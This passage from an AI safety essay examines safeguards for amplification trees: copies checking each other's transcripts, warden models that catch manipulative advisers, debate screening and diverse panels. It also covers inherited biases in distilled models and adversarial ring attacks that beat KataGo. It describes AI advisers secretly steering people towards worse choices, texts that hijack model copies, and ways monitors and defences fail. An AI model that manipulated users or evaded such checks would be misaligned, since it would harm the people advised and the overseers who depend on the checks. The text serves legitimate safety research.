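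His answer on politics depends on separating research from politics, which may not be possible. Whoever designs the second system has to decide whose instructions it will follow and what happens when people disagree, and these are political questions. Even the transit plan involves deciding whose bus routes to cut.

### Checking each other's transcripts

Udell calls another safeguard "thought policing", an idea he takes from Christiano. A second node reads the record of the first node's work, looking for signs that the first has stopped pursuing the task, and the tree discards the work of any node that fails the check. The check is meant to catch hijacked nodes. It might also catch an impaired node whose notes show skipped pages, but a copy who shares a misled node's mistake will probably approve that node's work.

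*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on 120 people. Each person made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI adviser. In two of the four, the adviser was secretly steering them towards a particular choice, usually a worse one. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

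The warden also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Its protective effect was smallest in that task and wasn't statistically significant there.

Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models also played the person being advised. The manipulative adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden that was the same model as the target, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the adviser. So a model observing a conversation can spot manipulation that it would fall for as a participant, which is encouraging for a tree in which copies check copies. But these wardens could warn the target before it decided, and the advisers were pushing particular choices, not trying to change anyone's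 values. The result doesn't show what would happen with a text that affects everyone who reads it, including the checker.

Letting any single checker reject a result works better than a majority vote against texts that affect most readers but not all. Suppose a text hijacks each copy who reads it 90% of the time. A majority vote would nearly always approve the result. If one objection is enough to discard it, the chance that the text hijacks the original node and all 43 checkers is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. But if each checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound work, 43 checkers would discard about 58% of it.

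Udell estimates that transcript checks would roughly double the cost of running the tree. This assumes nobody checks the checkers. If they need checking too, and each check costs half as much as the work it covers, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or twice the original cost. If each check costs as much as the work it covers, the total grows without limit as more layers of checks are added.

### Using debate to screen questions

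Transcript checks happen after a node has read the question. Saunders suggested to Udell that AI assistants could instead debate beforehand whether a question is too manipulative for a node to see. A human judge would decide, and the node would receive only questions that passed. If this worked, it could prevent all three kinds of failure.

But unless the debaters can settle the matter with descriptions or very short quotations, the judge may have to read the worrying parts of the question, which nobody is supposed to read. Another commenter on Udell's paper added that a debater wins by convincing the judge by whatever means work, so the debate itself could manipulate the judge, which is the problem the screen was meant to solve.

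In an exchange with Wei Dai about AI systems that filter messages, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to change the reader's mind, an equally skilled filter can predict its effect too. Dai worried about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy, where neither the reader nor the filter can determine which conclusions are right. Christiano replied that the filter might eventually detect that the errors kept pushing in one direction. He also granted that a filter receives only the message the attacker chose and, without the rejected ones for comparison, may be unable to distinguish a message selected for its persuasiveness from one that is persuasive because it is right.

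An amplification tree could partly solve this for text that its own nodes select. A node that picks the best of 1,000 drafts could also pass on a few randomly chosen rejected drafts. But if a message was written outside the tree, the tree couldn't get its rejected drafts.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead proposes a debate that still works when people answer some questions wrongly. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. When the debate depends on a person's answer, Bob may replace that answer with his own. He must commit beforehand to a rule for which answers he will replace, and the rule may cover at most a small share of questions, ε. If the person is wrong on no more than that share, Bob's rule can cover all their mistakes. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors up to that size.

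A written rule covering every possible question would be far too long. The proposal is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask the copy, for each question, whether to replace the answer. Testing the copy on random questions would show whether it replaces too many answers.

The main weakness is that the share ε depends on which questions are counted. A person might be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions people normally face, but debaters could learn to ask mostly those questions. A reader raised the opposite problem, that Bob might defeat true claims. Suppose a debate depends on 50 of a million equally likely questions. Those 50 are only 0.005% of the total, so if ε is 0.1%, Bob could replace the answers to all of them.

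Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could check some of them. Otherwise, developers would probably raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. They would then be basing the safety margin on how much caution still allowed useful work, which, according to the reply, "isn't amazing".

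### Panels of different people

None of these safeguards removes the weakness that copies share. A more direct remedy is to have different people answer the same question. Suppose a question fools 90% of the exemplar's copies but only 20% of other people, and each panel member is fooled independently at these rates.

| Panel | Chance that the majority is fooled |
|---|---|
| Three copies of the exemplar | 97.2% |
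| One copy and two other people | 32.8% |
| Three other people | 10.4% |
| Nine copies of the exemplar | 99.9% |
| Nine other people | 2.0% |

For three other people, the result is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Adding other people improves the result, whereas adding copies worsens it. This also holds for distress and hijacking, as long as the text affects only a minority of the panel.

This example favours panels because the question exploits the exemplar's own weakness. But many questions fool nearly everyone. In the bat-and-ball experiment where only 13% of people found the answer, a majority of three random participants would have been wrong about 95% of the time, and a well-chosen exemplar would have done better alone. Panel members should therefore each qualify as an exemplar but have different backgrounds and ways of thinking.

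Copying the same panel throughout the tree would bring back shared failures, like copying any fixed team. Drawing three people at random from a larger pool each time could avoid this. If a question always fools four people in a pool of 20, about 9% of the possible panels would have a fooled majority. Repeating the question with newly drawn panels would then reveal the right answer, because each panel is more likely to be right than wrong.

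Agreement between panel members is still weaker evidence than it seems if they have read the same books or trained in the same field. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Panels also make it less clear whose values the tree represents. Three people may disagree about a transit plan because one has made a mistake or because they care about different things, and a vote treats both cases the same way.

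### Asking the same question in other words

If a person is consistently wrong about a question, a tree can avoid the error only by asking something different, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out. The simplest way is to reword the question, which helps most when the wording causes the mistake, as in the card task with numbers and colours.

Suppose 30% of the possible wordings mislead the exemplar. If five copies each get a randomly chosen wording, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, and with 21 copies, about 3% of the time. If most wordings mislead the exemplar, voting makes a wrong answer more likely.

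Rewording could also protect nodes from the meaningless strings of characters that Udell imagines, since a string that depends on its exact characters probably wouldn't work after being paraphrased. A simple program could do the rewriting without any person reading the original. But rewording would keep a bad argument's meaning, and a human editor who found the argument convincing might make it clearer and more persuasive.

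Conflicting answers at least warn the parent to check, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a credible threat is still credible when the node's colleagues reword it.

### Warning and training the exemplar

Udell also relies on choosing a suitable exemplar and warning them about attempts to change their values. Psychologists have tested two ways of preparing people for persuasion. One is forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. The other is inoculation, which means giving people a weakened version of a misleading argument and showing them how to answer it.

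In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants talked to a model that was trying to change their view on a political subject. Some first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade people and may present information selectively. On average, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 59%).

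Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they give different weight to topics on which people moved a lot. Telling people which side the model would argue for didn't make the warning significantly more effective.

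Even a warning that halved the effect of a persuasive text would help only in some cases. Suppose the text would move the exemplar by 13 points, about as much as the AI models did in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments. An exemplar who starts at 40 would end at 53 without the warning and at 46.5 with it, so the warning would keep every copy on the original side of 50. An exemplar who starts at 45 would cross 50 with or without the warning.

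The experiments also don't show whether warned people became better at telling good arguments from bad. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports two meta-analyses, which found that people who were warned before receiving a message tended to resist it by strengthening their existing views. On subjects that mattered less to them, a warning could make people agree more before they heard the argument. A node that resists everything is of little use to a tree, because nodes also have to accept good evidence that they were wrong.

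Inoculation has a similar problem, because people who resist an argument haven't necessarily judged it correctly. Still, *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculated people resisted persuasion better than people who got no message or only arguments supporting their own view. They resisted new arguments as well as those they had practised against, which is encouraging because a developer can't list every argument a tree might produce.

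Measured gains in accuracy can be small. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that training people to assess accuracy made them better at recognising false statements supporting delays to climate action. The improvement was 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The training didn't help with true statements or with false ones supporting climate action. The researchers also tested for a general bias towards calling statements false, which earlier studies had suggested inoculation might cause.

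Little of this evidence shows how long the protection lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured people's views straight after the conversation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants, and 35 of those studies measured the effect immediately.

The fading of protection after training matters less in HCH than in ordinary life. If a developer copied the exemplar just after the training, every copy would start with the protection at its strongest. Every question could also come with a warning. Copies that start fresh wouldn't grow tired of it, but it wouldn't indicate which questions were dangerous. But the real person supplying training answers over several months would need refreshers.

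If a developer tests 1,000 candidates and picks the one whose views move least, that candidate may be stubborn or may have been lucky in the test. The developer could help rule out luck by testing again with new material, and stubbornness by including some true arguments that ought to change a careful person's mind.

### What the safeguards cost together

The exemplar has to be prepared only once, but most of the other safeguards multiply the work at every node. If three people each answer five wordings of a question, and each answer gets a transcript check, the node takes 30 pieces of work instead of one. A tree of 1,111,111 nodes would take about 33 million.

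This assumes that everyone answering a question shares the same subanswers. If each of the fifteen answers relies on its own subquestions, and those are also put to three people in five wordings, the number of answers is multiplied by fifteen again at every level. A tree with six levels below the root would then need about 171 million (15⁷) times as many answers at the bottom, not counting transcript checks.

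Udell expects a tree with his safeguards to perform much worse than competing AI systems. Developers therefore couldn't count on others using it, and a careful team might lose its lead to a less careful one. If safety depends on the careful team staying ahead, the safeguards could make the overall outcome worse.

One defender of HCH argues that inefficiency isn't a serious objection, because HCH was never meant to be efficient and could spend more than 99% of its time on making its answers robust. That reply is reasonable for an idealised tree of unlimited size, but a developer who spent 99% of a fixed budget on checks would have only 1% left for answering questions. With ten subquestions per node, a tree a hundred times smaller has two fewer levels.

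A developer could save money by using the expensive safeguards on only some questions. But checking one node in ten at random would leave nine in ten bad answers unchecked, and checking only the suspicious answers would miss a misled node whose answer looks ordinary.

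## What changes when a trained model answers in the person's place?

Safeguards that multiply the work at every node are practical only if people don't have to do most of that work. In practice, a distilled model would do it instead. Christiano points out that using one doesn't remove the person's weaknesses. A model that imitates someone competently will fail on the same inputs as that person, and training adds new weaknesses.

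### Inherited and added failures

The exemplar and the model fail on overlapping but probably not identical sets of questions.

| Who fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Both | An alarm detects 99% of intrusions. The exemplar says an alarm is 99% likely to be real, and the model learns to say the same. |
| Only the model | The model tends to answer "no". It advises against reporting a mistake, and also against keeping quiet about it. |
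| Only the exemplar | Tired after a long day, the exemplar misses a date on page 90. The model learned mostly from alert answers and finds it. |

How much the model's failures overlap with the exemplar's depends on how good the imitation is. A perfect copy would have exactly the same failures. A poor copy might avoid some of them, but it would probably also make many mistakes that the exemplar never makes.

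Comparing a distilled model's answers with the exemplar's may reveal failures added by distillation, but it can't detect errors they share. On the alarm question, both answers are 99%, so the comparison would count the model's answer as a success.

Christiano hopes to reduce inherited failures by alternating security amplification with training, so that each new model learns from a tree that is harder to attack than the previous model. He accepts that this can remove only the weaknesses that came from the person. Weaknesses from the learning process, or from limits on what a model can learn, need separate solutions.

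### Do language models make human mistakes?

Current language models are an imperfect guide to what a distilled model would inherit, because they learned from text by a huge number of people instead of one careful exemplar. Older models often made mistakes that people typically wouldn't. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a study of GPT-3.5 in which many wrong answers came from such slips, including reasoning correctly and then giving the wrong answer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research in which errors like the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem appeared in models trained only to predict text, and became less common after training to follow instructions.

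Whether a newer model errs like a person seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. In the first question of one pair, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

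Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models answered six questions about preferences more like people, but answered ten questions about beliefs more rationally. The belief questions covered errors such as neglecting how rare something is. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the human answer to five of the six preference questions and the rational answer to all ten belief questions. Telling models to think like a rational investor helped only modestly. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may partly explain the human-like preferences, but they didn't test this.

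If the pattern holds, capable models will make fewer of the errors that a calculation can expose, but keep more of the errors in which wording changes what someone wants. The second kind is worse for a tree that is supposed to learn the exemplar's values. Distillation could also undo some of the improvement, because a model that would have solved the alarm problem correctly will learn to answer 99% if the exemplar's answers teach it to.

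In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight human biases. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. One framing question offered a choice between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. On framing questions, Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer 74% of the time, compared with 18% for phi-4, a newer model from the same family. Larger models were generally less biased, and more detailed questions usually reduced bias. But extra detail made models more likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain.

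Models from 2025 and 2026 still differ from people in both directions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested six models for 16 bias effects found in a human sample, and each model showed between 5 and 11 of them. In a test of whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it, five of the six models showed the opposite effect. In another task, where the best strategy was always to bet on the more likely outcome, every model did so but only 30% of people did.

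The models were meant to stand in for particular people, but on most tasks their answers correlated only weakly with those people's answers. A developer who used such a model to look for one exemplar's weaknesses would therefore miss many. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) also found that models told to act like people showed the biases people show, but mostly failed to reproduce how those biases changed when people had more to keep in mind.

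Some failures are exaggerated versions of human ones. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Both sometimes preferred doing nothing to acting, but the models did so more strongly. A second study with 490 people found a bias that people didn't share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the action they recommended. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

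*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* reports that models given a specific task left out safety-critical information that they would report when the question was open. People do something similar when they concentrate on one thing and miss another in plain sight. This could matter in a tree because every node has a specific task. A model that mentions a gas leak when asked to describe a site might leave it out when asked only for the cost of the pipes.

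### Go as a test of amplification

None of these experiments shows whether repeated amplification removes a blind spot. Go offers a partial test, because the best Go programs learn by a method much like iterated amplification. Christiano explains the similarity in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program amplifies the network by using it to look ahead in a 1,600-step search, which usually finds a better move than the network would have suggested alone. Training then distills the search into the network by teaching it to pick that move directly, which makes the next search stronger.

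KataGo learns in the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

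If amplification reliably removed blind spots, more search should have solved the problem.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games after a 2,400-fold increase. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. At ten million steps, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

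This is probably because every step of the search relies on the same network. If the network evaluates rings incorrectly, looking further ahead repeats the error until the search reaches the capture itself. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of later work, suggested that newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. In an amplification tree, the copies of the model would share the same error.

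### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions with rings. The new version almost never lost to the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against this version and two other defences. One defence repeated a cycle of attack and repair for nine rounds. The other replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different design that might not have had the same blind spot.

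| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these rings about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo's defence against one didn't work against the next.

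The defences did make attacks harder. A new opponent beat the version from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little effort compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training against enough different attacks might eventually work.

The blind spot may come from self-play. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither copy would use. An amplification tree also consists of copies of one model, so the copies may never produce the question that would expose their shared mistake.

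Tseng and colleagues proposed training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. The methods generally made programs harder to exploit than training alone did, but a newly trained opponent still beat every program more than half the time. Outside games, *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but the attacker then learned a different strategy and found a new weakness.

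In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

Wang and colleagues trained their opponent against KataGo itself, and could run KataGo's network on any position. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, apparently without finding the ring attack. The experiments therefore show that amplification can leave a serious weakness for a determined searcher to find, but not that a tree would often come across one in ordinary work.

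KataGo also learned without imitating people. Its weakness with rings is an added failure that people don't share, so the experiments don't test whether amplification would remove a mistake like the exemplar's about alarms.

Go's search wasn't designed for security. It evaluates whole board positions, whereas meta-execution tries to keep nodes from seeing anything large enough to harm them, so a tree that uses meta-execution might do better. But every game of Go ends with a winner, which corrects the network when its estimates are wrong, and most questions have no such check. Christiano agreed in a comment that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. If a blind spot can persist in Go despite that much correction, one about politics or ethics could presumably persist too.

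AlexMennen (2018) observes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually judge a Go program only by how well it plays, without separating its ability from its goals. The ring attack makes KataGo play badly but doesn't give it a new goal, so it is much more like misleading a node than hijacking one.

### Testing a model and attacking it

A model is far easier to test than a person. Knipper and colleagues collected 2,887,500 responses, which would take one person about 14 years at the pace in Christiano's estimate, 200,000 questions a year. A model can also start afresh for each question, as methods for forecasting rare failures require. After finding a failure, a developer can retrain the model and repeat the whole test.

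The same features help an attacker. Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing when it played without search. Training the attack took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, equivalent to about five hours on 100. Nobody could search for a person's weaknesses this way, because the search would take far too long and, if it succeeded, could harm the person.

A developer could keep the model private and search for its failures first. That gives some protection, but an attack that works on one system can work on another. The opponent trained to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training. A Go expert on the team studied the ring attack and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer. An attacker might likewise practise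 on a public model before trying a private one.

When a test finds a question that misleads the model, the developer can ask the exemplar the same question. If the exemplar gets it right, that answer is a useful training example. If the exemplar makes the same mistake, closer imitation won't help. The developer has to change how the exemplar works, perhaps by adding a rule to turn percentages into counts, and then retrain the model on the new answers. But if a text seems to have hijacked the model, the developer can't ethically show that text to the exemplar to find out whether the model inherited the weakness.
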